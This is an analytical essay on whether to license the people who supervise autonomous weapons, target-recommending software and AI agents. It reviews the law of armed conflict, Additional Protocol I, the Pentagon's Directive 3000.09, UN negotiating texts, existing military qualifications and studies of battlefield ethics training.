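# Licensing the people who supervise autonomous weapons and AI agents

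## What a supervisor's licence is meant to secure

Under a licensing scheme, a person would need a supervisor's licence to control an AI system able to do serious harm. In the military version, only people with a credential in the law and ethics of armed conflict could control autonomous weapons or approve targets that software proposes. A broader version would also cover people who supervise civilian AI systems. Both versions regulate the supervisors rather than the machines, on the premise that a qualified supervisor will catch errors that an unqualified one would let through.

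An officer in a military targeting cell might see a building on her screen that software has flagged as a probable weapons store after comparing drone video, intercepted calls and old intelligence reports. She can approve or reject the target. Israel describes a roughly similar process, according to Outlook India (2026), in which data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference information, the analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Center for Security Policy says that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. That rate averages one every 86 seconds, though many people share such work and the figure does not measure the time spent on each decision.

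Suppose the supervisor has a licence. It is good evidence that she once took a course and passed a test. It is much weaker evidence that she properly supervised the decision about the building on the screen, because it doesn't show whether she had time to watch the video or whether her commander would have accepted a refusal.

### Credentials, systems and loops

A credential can be a licence or a certificate. A licence is permission from an authority without which a person may not do a task; driving without one is an offence however well you drive. A certificate is a statement that a person has met a standard, and it need not be a condition of doing anything. Armed forces also use unit qualifications, in which a commander signs off a named person for a named job on particular equipment. These are the most closely tied to the real work, but they mean little once the person changes unit or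 the software changes. Licensing supervisors gives an authority the power to bar them from supervising, whereas a certificate records what they knew on the day of the test.

The systems that supervisors oversee also vary. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, explains that sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Such a weapon need not contain any AI; landmines, for example, meet the definition.

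The software on the officer's screen is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person. The ICRC distinguishes such systems from autonomous weapons, and Rickli, in Arab News, criticises the UN talks on autonomous weapons as too narrow because they leave out the use of AI to generate targets. A licence written only for autonomous weapons would not cover this officer either. The civilian counterpart is increasingly the AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. An agent might find a fault in a company's software, rewrite the code and install the new version while an engineer reads a summary.

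Three phrases describe how much control the person has. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as the officer does. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the system. Missile defence on warships works this way. Soldiers oversee the system without approving each strike, according to Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene, as with a mine already in the ground. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* draws a similar distinction between "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "human-supervised" ones, which an operator can override.

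None of these are agreed legal categories, as Outlook India points out, and real cases do not fit them neatly. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation that the magazine summarises, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board, not a person, then chose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks. The account is based on Ukrainian officials, specialists and an examination of the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

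### The law she would have to know

The law of armed conflict (LOAC), also called international humanitarian law, binds the parties to a war. Three of its duties govern attacks.

Distinction means aiming only at military targets. In *What Comes After Geneva?*, Reed, a soldier trained in the law of armed conflict who attended a drone school near Kyiv, describes how hard this is through a narrow video feed. On the screen, a medic carrying a light weapon looks much like an infantryman helping to carry a stretcher. The medic may carry the weapon in self-defence and remain protected. Helping with the stretcher doesn't protect the infantryman, but the wounded man on it is protected.

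Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In Gisel's example, an enemy radar sits on infrastructure that civilians also use. The radar is a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh what else the attack would destroy.

The principle of precautions requires feasible care to avoid civilian harm, including checking the target and calling off the attack when the facts change. Gisel notes in Head Topics that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires, and the law then protects him. An officer who approved the strike ten minutes earlier has to notice the change and stop the attack, if she still can.

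In the ICRC's view, these legal duties require human judgement about the particular situation, and the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack cannot hand that judgement to a machine. If the law relies this much on human judgement, it is reasonable to ask who is exercising it.

### Why require a credential

A credential would set a minimum standard. The case of the medic with a rifle has a right answer that many people would not guess, and an officer who does not know it will get the case wrong however much time she has. An examination can keep her from supervising until she learns it. Driving tests similarly exclude people who lack the minimum skill, though they do little to identify the best drivers.

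A licence might also make refusal easier. An officer who rejects a dozen targets in a row may simply look slow, but a licensed one could point to the standards of a profession, as a doctor can when declining to do something. The usual example of a good refusal is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet lieutenant colonel who in 1983 judged a computer warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion piece, credits his instinct and "professional reason". This is only suggestive, since it is a single case that is famous because it ended well. We also can't tell how much Petrov's training contributed and how much his temperament did.

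A licence is also meant to secure a public standard. States describe human control in phrases that outsiders cannot check. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", and France refers to a commander's "appropriate control", whose scope varies with the system and the context, according to a French admiral quoted in Arab News. A published syllabus and pass mark would settle only a small part of what those phrases leave open, but anyone could read the standard, and an ally could ask whether a partner's officers had met it.

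Finally, an authority can take a licence away. An officer's run of careless approvals may fall well short of a crime that a military court could prove. Suspending the licence is then an alternative to prosecuting the officer or doing nothing.

However, some critics worry that human oversight serves mainly to legitimise imperfect AI systems, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). A licence could make this worse, because after a bad strike the ministry can point to a qualified officer, who takes the blame for a decision she may have had no real means of changing. Licensing also limits the number of supervisors. A force that runs short of them will either give each one more targets to supervise or waive the licence requirement, and both defeat the purpose of licensing.

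### Who has proposed what

No state or international body appears to have issued, or formally proposed, a LOAC licence specifically for supervisors of AI systems. Armed forces do not publish all their internal qualifications, so a scheme inside one of them could go unnoticed. There are, however, related ideas in the public record.

The nearest diplomatic text is a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Under this *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, states should give operators and the chain of command "appropriate guidance, training and instructions", and should train personnel to understand what the weapon can and cannot do. The draft contains no examination or certificate, and it gives nobody the power to bar an untrained operator. The group's 2023 report had already called for adequate training, according to Digital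 Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The wording can still change. The group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN (2026) meeting transcript. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will bind them.

Other proposals rely on restrictions other than a supervisor's licence. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020) would require authorisation from a higher level of command when the weapon poses a greater risk to civilians. Rank is a poor measure of competence, since a general may understand the software less well than a sergeant. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit where, when and against what the rest may operate.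 It asks for effective human supervision but proposes no test for the supervisor. ControlAI, a campaign organisation, proposes licences, but for the developers and operators of very large AI models.

The proposal closest to a personal licence is a civilian one, the "AI driver's licence" that joshua w proposed on the forum LessWrong. Users of advanced AI systems would have to hold it. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce the rule through audits and penalties. The proposers provisionally define "advanced" as the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act. They estimate that study and testing would take five to twelve hours, all online. One class of licence would cover every system, applicants would face no background check, and the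 licence would be permanent unless new models forced a reassessment. Companies that deploy the systems would have to check that their users hold a licence.

The comparison with driving makes this plan look stronger than it is. A British learner has to pass a theory test and also drive on a road in front of an examiner, but the AI licence would require only the theory test. The plan is also aimed mainly at people who would misuse a working system out of malice or ignorance. The officer has nearly the opposite problem, since she means well and the system may be wrong. The proposers concede that licensing users would not guarantee that the AI behaves safely. A commenter under the post doubted that the test would measure expertise, and expected it to enforce whatever rules a committee and some pressure groups had agreed on.

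### What good supervision takes

Oversight quality is how reliably supervision detects and stops wrong actions without stopping too many right ones. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. An officer who approves everything stops none of the ten, while one who rejects everything stops all ten but also blocks the ninety correct proposals, which makes the software useless. A good officer might stop eight of the ten and wrongly reject five of the ninety. Judging how well an officer supervises requires finding out afterwards which ten targets were wrong, because credentials and approval rates alone are not enough.

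Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work fails this, and so does a workplace that ignores her objections as a matter of course.
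- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, how she could intervene and what would follow.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the courses open to her and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants what the role requires, which is to reduce risk while giving other interests their due weight.

On their account, the first three conditions make up moral responsibility, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a legal definition. If they are right, a licence does not make an officer morally responsible for a strike that she cannot stop, or when she cannot know what is wrong with it. They deliberately leave competence off the list because a competent person, who knows what to do and can do it, is already more likely to meet the conditions. A licence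 certifies competence, so even a perfect one shows only that its holder is more likely to meet the conditions for effective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not measure any supervisors. They leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague so that their account can apply across settings. The account is still useful for asking what a course in law and ethics could supply. They think training could in principle help with all four conditions, but they mean training of every kind, including practice with a system's errors and drills for taking control, which is much broader than a course in law and ethics.

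Such a course does almost nothing for causal power. It can teach the officer that she has a duty to call off an unlawful attack, which gives her grounds for refusing, but it can't give her a working button or a commander who listens. It also doesn't do much for self-control, which exhaustion and long, dull watches weaken. It gives her about half of the epistemic access she needs. She learns which questions to ask about the men with the stretcher, but not how often this software mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, and a few seconds per target may be too little time to find out anything. She is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision.

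The main hope for ethics teaching is that it will give supervisors fitting intentions. Reed gives a reason for caution. He writes that when students at the drone school discussed attacks on medical evacuations, some of them "treated uncertainty as permission" and argued legal protection away as an inconvenience. This is one man's recollection of an improvised wartime course, and he does not report how much law the students had learned. But students need to know something about a rule to argue it away, and it would be hard to distinguish those students from the others with a written examination.

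### From credential to outcome

For a licence to improve what happens to the building on the officer's screen, five things have to go right:

1. The licence covers the person who really decides. That may be the officer, or it may be whoever set the software's threshold for a "probable" weapons store. In Zaporizhzhia it would have to include whoever sent the drone towards the petrol station.
2. The course teaches what matters for the decision, which includes the machine's habits of error as well as the law.
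3. The test is valid, meaning that people who pass it do supervise better than people who fail.
4. The holder can use what she knows at work, with enough time and information and the authority to say no.
5. Misuse has consequences, so that someone looks at bad approvals and can withdraw the licence.

One broken link is enough to spoil the result. A better syllabus doesn't help an officer who has ten seconds per target, and ample time doesn't help if the real choice was made before the decision reached her. Small weaknesses also add up. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59 times in 100. Losing the fifth link takes longer to have an effect, because individual decisions look no different until officers learn that nobody is checking.

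## What armed forces already require of people who control weapons

The officer in the targeting cell doesn't need a LOAC licence, but many rules already cover what she and the people around her should know. Treaties require most states to teach their forces the law. The Pentagon requires its services to train the operators of autonomous weapons. Two jobs close to hers, directing air strikes and estimating civilian harm, already require a personal qualification.

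### Five articles of Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I is the 1977 treaty that extended the protection of the Geneva Conventions in wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions in attack.

Article 6, "Qualified persons", requires states to try, in peacetime as well as in war, to train people who can help apply the treaties. Their main task would be to assist Protecting Powers, the neutral states that look after one belligerent's interests in its dealings with the other. Each state decides whom to recruit and how to train them, and may send the ICRC a list of names. The article has very little to do with weapons, and being on the list does not affect a person's authority over an attack.

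Article 57 makes "those who plan or decide upon an attack" responsible for proportionality and for precautions, including choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down. The phrase applies to people according to what they do, whatever their rank or training. It covers the officer who approves the building on her screen, because she is deciding upon an attack. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the engineer who set the software's threshold for a "probable" weapons store, since he planned no particular attack. States have also disagreed about how far down the ranks the phrase applies. Switzerland ratified the treaty with a reservation that these duties bound only commanders of battalions and larger formations, which it withdrew in 2005. The article also requires an attack to be called off when the facts change, but assigns that duty to nobody in particular, so in practice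 it falls on whoever can still stop the weapon.

Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level". A lieutenant approving targets on a tablet may be well below that level. The treaty sets no qualification for the adviser and does not oblige the commander to follow the advice.

Article 83 obliges states to spread knowledge of the treaties and to include them in military instruction. Its second paragraph is the closest the Protocol comes to a standard for individuals. Military and civilian authorities who take on responsibility for applying the treaties in wartime must be "fully acquainted" with the text, but nobody has to examine them on it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches, and ensure that their subordinates know their obligations. A commander could meet that last duty with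 a rigorous course or with just a lecture and a reference card.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to teach the law of war, commanders to make sure their people know it, and whoever decides on an attack to take precautions. It does not make training a condition of deciding on an attack. A state that trains nobody breaches Article 83, but its untrained lieutenant may still approve a strike, and the strike is lawful if she follows the rules on attack. This is defensible, because the Protocol has to work for conscript armies and for forces that have lost most of their officers, and a ban on attacks by uncertified people would outlaw careful attacks along with careless ones. States are free to create a personal licence themselves.

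### The Pentagon's training rules for autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, ties training to particular weapons. The American phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from its rules on design. The training duties are spread across several officials:

- The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness sets policy for training individuals, units and staffs on these weapons.
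- The armed services establish the training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.
- The services also "certify that operators have been trained" to exercise judgement and to use the system with care under LOAC, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire.
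- Before most new kinds of autonomous weapon enter service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it.
- Commanders in the field must use each weapon in a manner consistent with its operators' training.

The directive requires a service to certify that its operators have had the training, but not to issue them individual credentials. It sets no course length, pass mark, examiner or expiry date, and no procedure for withdrawing the certification from an operator who performs badly. A service could therefore comply by creating a demanding individual qualification or by simply recording attendance.

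The certification also applies only to operators, whom the directive defines as people who operate a platform or weapon system. Those who authorise or direct a weapon's use must act with appropriate care and within the law. Commanders must have training that explains the system's limits, but nobody has to certify that they have taken it.

The directive does require "workforce certification processes" for one group, the staff who test and verify the weapons. Engineers who alter a weapon's software after the initial operational tests must check that they have not degraded its critical safety features. The services must keep their training under review, but the directive has no matching rule that operators requalify after an update. An operator could therefore hold a valid certification for a weapon that no longer behaves as it did in training.

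Some weapons are exempt from the senior officials' review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for others when there is an urgent military need. In both cases, the directive still requires the services to certify operators, and rightly so, because a force is most tempted to put an untrained person at the controls when the need is urgent.

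These requirements may not cover the officer. The directive applies only to weapon systems, and the software she uses doesn't fire anything. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. Software built into a missile battery would probably count, while a separate intelligence application probably would not, even if both showed her the same building. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system. If the Pentagon accepted that, the duty to certify operators would presumably extend to the people who run such software.

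### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum also calls for expanded training. A law firm writing on Mondaq described it as an effort to speed up AI adoption and thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

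A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new text shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. His office listed questions about friendly fire, civilian safety in host countries and whether allies had been briefed, and set a deadline of 26 June for answers.

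The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have become public by early December. In late July, Tan (2026) was still discussing how the Pentagon should define these weapons, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon could have updated the directive without disclosing it. It revised its targeting doctrine that way in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version that outsiders can check, and what an updated directive would require of operators is unknown.

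The Pentagon is reorganising its workforce for drones and other unmanned systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November about a new headquarters for these systems, due to begin operating by October 2027. The memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on "career fields and ratings for robotics", a rating being a sailor's trade. Military trades usually have entry standards and qualifications, so this policy could determine who operates autonomous weapons. Vincent does not report whether those trades will involve any law.

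The Pentagon appears to be short of people to teach its guidelines on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Officials wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines. The office that helps to manage education on them had filled three of its ten authorized posts and had little prospect of filling the rest. The tenets are separate from the operator training in the directive, but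 a department that cannot fill those posts would have trouble examining thousands of supervisors.

### "Should" and "must" at the United Nations

Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states "should" provide training and take measures against automation bias. They "must" ensure individual accountability, suppress violations of the law, and have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents. The draft would therefore require a state to investigate an operator after a suspect strike, but only recommend that it train the operator beforehand.

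Existing law probably explains much of the difference. States already have to suppress breaches of LOAC, so a "must" there adds little to their obligations. No general treaty obliges them to teach an operator how a particular autonomous weapon fails. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes turning the section that contains one of the training clauses into a set of binding requirements. It would first delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which presents the section's contents as going beyond what the law requires.

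The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026, but the report may not have kept the December wording on training. The list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a revised draft circulated the day before adoption. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations made partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were deleted. The group's Dutch chair presents the outcome as a set of elements on human judgement and control, reduction of risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. He mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which would be hard to meet without training. Neither he nor Austria mentions the training clauses themselves, so their statements don't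 show whether the final report kept the December "should", changed it to "must" or dropped the clauses.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records some of the earlier cuts. The July draft kept detailed measures on human control, along with testing in realistic environments, but it had lost a restriction limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That omission makes the supervisor's job harder, because somebody has to notice when a target's status changes. A tank is nearly always a lawful target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon.

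States also differ on what they agreed to. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. A common credential would have to address both positions.

On 21 November 2026, the Review Conference of the parent convention issued the two-year mandate to develop an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the word "develop" was a compromise because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews reports that the group may still recommend a binding protocol. A treaty duty to train operators therefore remains possible, but is unlikely before the end of 2028.

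The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, made outside the UN process, already covers more people because it concerns military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They accept that people who use these systems, or approve their use, should be trained well enough to understand the systems' capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes the officer, even if her software is not a weapon. However, the declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't call for a test.

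### How an attack controller qualifies

Armed forces do already stop unqualified people from taking part in some lethal decisions. A joint terminal attack controller is a service member, often on the ground with the troops, who directs aircraft against targets close to friendly forces. The details vary between countries and have changed over the years, but American and NATO standards follow roughly this sequence:

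1. The candidate takes an initial course on aircraft, weapons, radio procedure and the planning of air support, and practises in a simulator.
2. He then carries out a set number of "controls", each of which takes an aircraft through a complete attack, under an instructor's supervision. A typical minimum is about a dozen, including some at night.
3. An evaluator watches him run an attack and grades him on it.
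4. His commander certifies him for the job.
5. He keeps the qualification by carrying out further controls, typically six every six months, and by passing a new evaluation about every eighteen months. If he lapses, he may control aircraft only under supervision until he requalifies.

During an attack, the controller reads the pilot a standard nine-line briefing that includes the target's location, elevation and description, and the position of friendly troops. The pilot reads back the critical items. After the two confirm they are looking at the same object, the controller clears the aircraft to release its weapon or calls an abort. Under the tightest form of control, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target for every attack. Under the loosest, one clearance covers several attacks within limits the controller sets, which is close to supervising an autonomous weapon.

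Most of this tests procedure and attention, as it should. In December 2001 an American controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his satellite navigation receiver, which restarted showing his own position instead of the target's. The resulting strike killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies, and a course in LOAC would not have prevented it. Controllers do learn the rules of engagement and how to limit civilian harm, and an evaluator can fail one who ignores civilians near the target. But the standards count controls and include no separate examination in law or ethics of the kind a LOAC licence would involve. The ground commander, not the controller, normally answers for the choice of target.

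If troops are under fire and have no qualified controller with them, American doctrine allows an unqualified soldier to guide the aircraft in, and the pilot takes on more of the work. A supervisor's licence would need a similar emergency exception, but a force short of licence holders could start using it routinely.

### How a collateral damage analyst qualifies

The second credential covers the people who estimate how much civilian harm a planned strike would cause. The American military sets out the method in an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, numbered 3160.01, and reserves formal estimates for analysts who have passed an approved course. They learn to work through five levels, and stop at the first one that shows a low enough risk:

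1. Confirm what the target is, and check whether any civilian or protected building lies within range of the weapon's effects.
2. Compare the size of the target with the accuracy of broad classes of weapon.
3. Look for a specific weapon and fuse that would keep the effects away from those buildings.
4. Refine the estimate with details such as the construction of nearby buildings and the direction of attack.
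5. If civilians are still at risk, estimate how many casualties to expect.

The last step uses tables of how many people typically occupy a kind of building by day and by night. Suppose a table lists three people for every 100 square metres of a house at night, and 200 square metres of a neighbouring house lie within the weapon's reach. The analyst starts from six people at risk and adjusts for the likely severity of the damage. If the result exceeds the limit a commander may accept, someone more senior decides.

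The method is known to leave out weapon malfunctions and people who enter the area after the analyst has finished, such as a family walking into the street. It also does not determine proportionality, for example whether six expected casualties would be excessive for a weapons store. The commander makes that judgement, usually with a lawyer's advice. The course therefore tests almost only procedure. The law is built into the method through lists of protected sites and thresholds for referring a decision to a higher level of command, so an analyst can follow it correctly without forming a view on whether the strike is right.

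These two credentials show that armed forces will accept qualification requirements that limit when a commander can strike. They are weaker evidence that a LOAC licence would work, because legal judgement is harder to test. An evaluator can see whether a controller gave the wrong coordinates, and an instructor can check an analyst's arithmetic, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether striking the weapons store is lawful. It is also hard to say how much either credential has reduced civilian harm, since forces introduced them alongside better weapons, sensors and rules.

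### Who in one strike would need the licence

At least five people affect what happens to the building on the officer's screen. The table shows what each one decides and what existing rules, mainly American ones, require of them. The last column shows whether each would need a credential under the current military proposal, which covers anyone who controls an autonomous weapon or approves a target that software proposes.

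| Person | What they settle | What existing rules ask | Covered by the proposed licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the software treats as a probable weapons store | Testing and legal review if the product counts as a weapon; no LOAC credential | No |
| Analyst | Whether the evidence fits the label, and how many civilians are at risk | A course and certification for formal damage estimates | No, unless she also approves targets |
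| Legal adviser | Whether to advise that the strike is lawful | Availability to commanders under Article 82; American military lawyers must be licensed to practise law | No |
| Operator | When to launch, and whether to abort | Training that the service certifies, if the system is a weapon | Yes, if the weapon is autonomous |
| Approving commander | Whether to accept the target and the expected harm | Precautions under Article 57, duties to subordinates under Article 87, training without certification | Yes |

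The proposal does cover the officer, who is the approving commander for this building. This adds to the existing credentials, which vouch for the training of controllers, damage analysts and weapon operators but not for hers. She makes the judgement that involves the most law, yet she currently needs only the authority to accept the civilian deaths.

But the developer may have influenced her choice a year earlier. If the software marks a building as probable at 60 per cent confidence instead of 90, she will see many more doubtful buildings, and she may never learn which threshold he chose. Licensing every developer would be clumsy, because many are civilians working for contractors, their code may serve several armed forces, and most will never see a target. Testing the product is a better check on them. The specialist in the officer's own unit who adjusts the settings before an operation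 is harder to classify. He may look like technical support, but he decides which buildings she will see when he chooses the types of target, the area and the confidence level. If the weapon is autonomous, choosing those settings may be the last human decision before it strikes.

It would make more sense to tie the licence to powers than to job titles. Anyone who can approve a target, set the limits within which a machine selects one, or stop an attack in progress would need a licence, with a different practical test for each power. A specialist who sets the limits would have to show that he knows what happens to civilians when he lowers a threshold, and an operator who can stop an attack would have to show that she can recognise a changed scene and abort in time. Half the people in a small unit might need a licence, and a commander could avoid licensing so many by concentrating the powers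 in one overworked officer.

Rank also makes a licence harder to enforce. If the expected harm exceeds the officer's limit, the decision on the weapons store goes to a general, who needs the licence at least as much as she does. An examiner may be less willing to fail a general than a lieutenant, and it is unclear whether anyone would delay a strike because the general's qualification had expired.

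## Whether training in law and ethics changes conduct in war

Under a licensing scheme, both the officer and the general who outranks her would have to pass a course in law and ethics before she could approve a strike on the building on her screen. The course is worthwhile only if it changes what they do afterwards. The ICRC and other organisations train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters in the law of armed conflict (LOAC) every year. Yet very little quantitative research has tested whether the training affects how they behave in battle, according to *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024). Andrew Bell, who works for the ICRC, did much of the existing research.

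### From the classroom to the strike

Most courses begin with the rules on whom a soldier may attack, whom he must spare, and how he must treat the wounded. An instructor can then take a strike that went wrong and ask what the people involved should have checked. In scenario drills, trainees face the same problems in a field exercise. For example, an actor playing a wounded enemy reaches into his jacket, and the trainee has two seconds to decide whether to shoot. Some armies also have commanders lead the discussion in their own units, on the theory that soldiers care more about what their captain expects than about what a visiting lawyer says.

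*Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) draws on a proposal for decision games, case studies and debriefings about morally ambiguous situations. Trainees would practise noticing that a decision has a moral side, which is easy to miss when the decision arrives as a routine task.

Training in law and ethics is meant to change conduct in three steps. An officer learns that the law protects a wounded man on a stretcher, comes to believe that she ought to hold fire for his sake even if an armed man escapes, and then holds fire at four in the morning with her commander waiting. A written examination can easily test her knowledge of the law. It tests her beliefs poorly, because candidates know which opinions the examiner wants, and it can't test her conduct under pressure unless the examiner recreates that pressure.

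*The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018), a study for the ICRC, describes a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College in which instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many of the cadets went along, although they had probably heard the rules before. They were shocked when they later heard the recordings in class, and said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for a moral compass. The college has since made training under duress part of its ethics programme.

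### Ninety minutes in Iraq

The main field study of an ethics course, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2011), took place in an American infantry brigade in Iraq. Army surveys in 2006 and 2007 had found that only about a third of soldiers there would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant, and that 13 to 14 per cent had damaged private property unnecessarily. A general then ordered the course for every soldier under his command.

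The course lasted 60 to 90 minutes. A leader went over the army's values and the basic principles of the law of armed conflict, then showed short clips from war films and asked scripted questions. After a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers search a village just after a fight, the group discussed how to cope with stress and which warning signs to look for, such as killing animals or smashing things for no reason. A clip from *Black Hawk Down* raised the problem of telling whether a child is a combatant. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the lowest rank.

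Warner and colleagues compared two anonymous surveys of the brigade, which had about 3,500 soldiers. The first, in August 2007, included 397 soldiers. The training ran from December to January. Three to four months later, the team randomly selected 500 soldiers for the second survey, and 421 took part.

| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
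| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Said unit members ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |
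| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

These are large changes for an hour and a half of teaching. If the samples represent the brigade, about 300 fewer soldiers would have admitted to damaging property. After the course, two in five still did not say they would report a comrade for mistreating someone. Results were mixed on the rules of engagement, the topic closest to the subject of a LOAC licence. The share of soldiers who would report a comrade for violating the rules rose from 37.3 to 62.0 per cent, but there was no significant change in how many said that comrades modified or ignored them. This lack of change is not strong evidence that the course failed. Only 13 soldiers before the course and 11 after it said that comrades ignored the rules, and a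 survey of this size could not have detected a modest improvement.

It is harder to tell how much of the change the course caused. The whole brigade took it, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and the surveys were anonymous, so nobody could track individual soldiers over time. All the figures come from soldiers' own reports. Soldiers could interpret "unnecessarily" differently, and one who has just heard his commander's view of vandalism may remember his own conduct more favorably.

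Warner and colleagues reply that conduct should have worsened over the deployment. In the wider army survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer described more misconduct and were less willing to report it, and the trained group had seen somewhat more combat than the untrained one. But the combat questions covered the whole deployment, and the trained group had been deployed some months longer. About half of each group had come under attack or ambush. If the trained group took many more months to reach that share, its recent months were probably calmer. Violence across Iraq was also lower in the spring of 2008 than in the summer of 2007.

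This matters because combat was the best predictor of misconduct in the study. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences raised the odds of mistreating civilians or their property by about 7 per cent, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. Post-traumatic stress disorder made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for combat. The course probably did some good, because so many answers moved in the same direction, but lighter combat could account for part of the fall in misconduct. It explains less of the jump in soldiers' willingness to report misconduct, since their leaders had specifically discussed reporting with them.

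### Knowing the rule and keeping it

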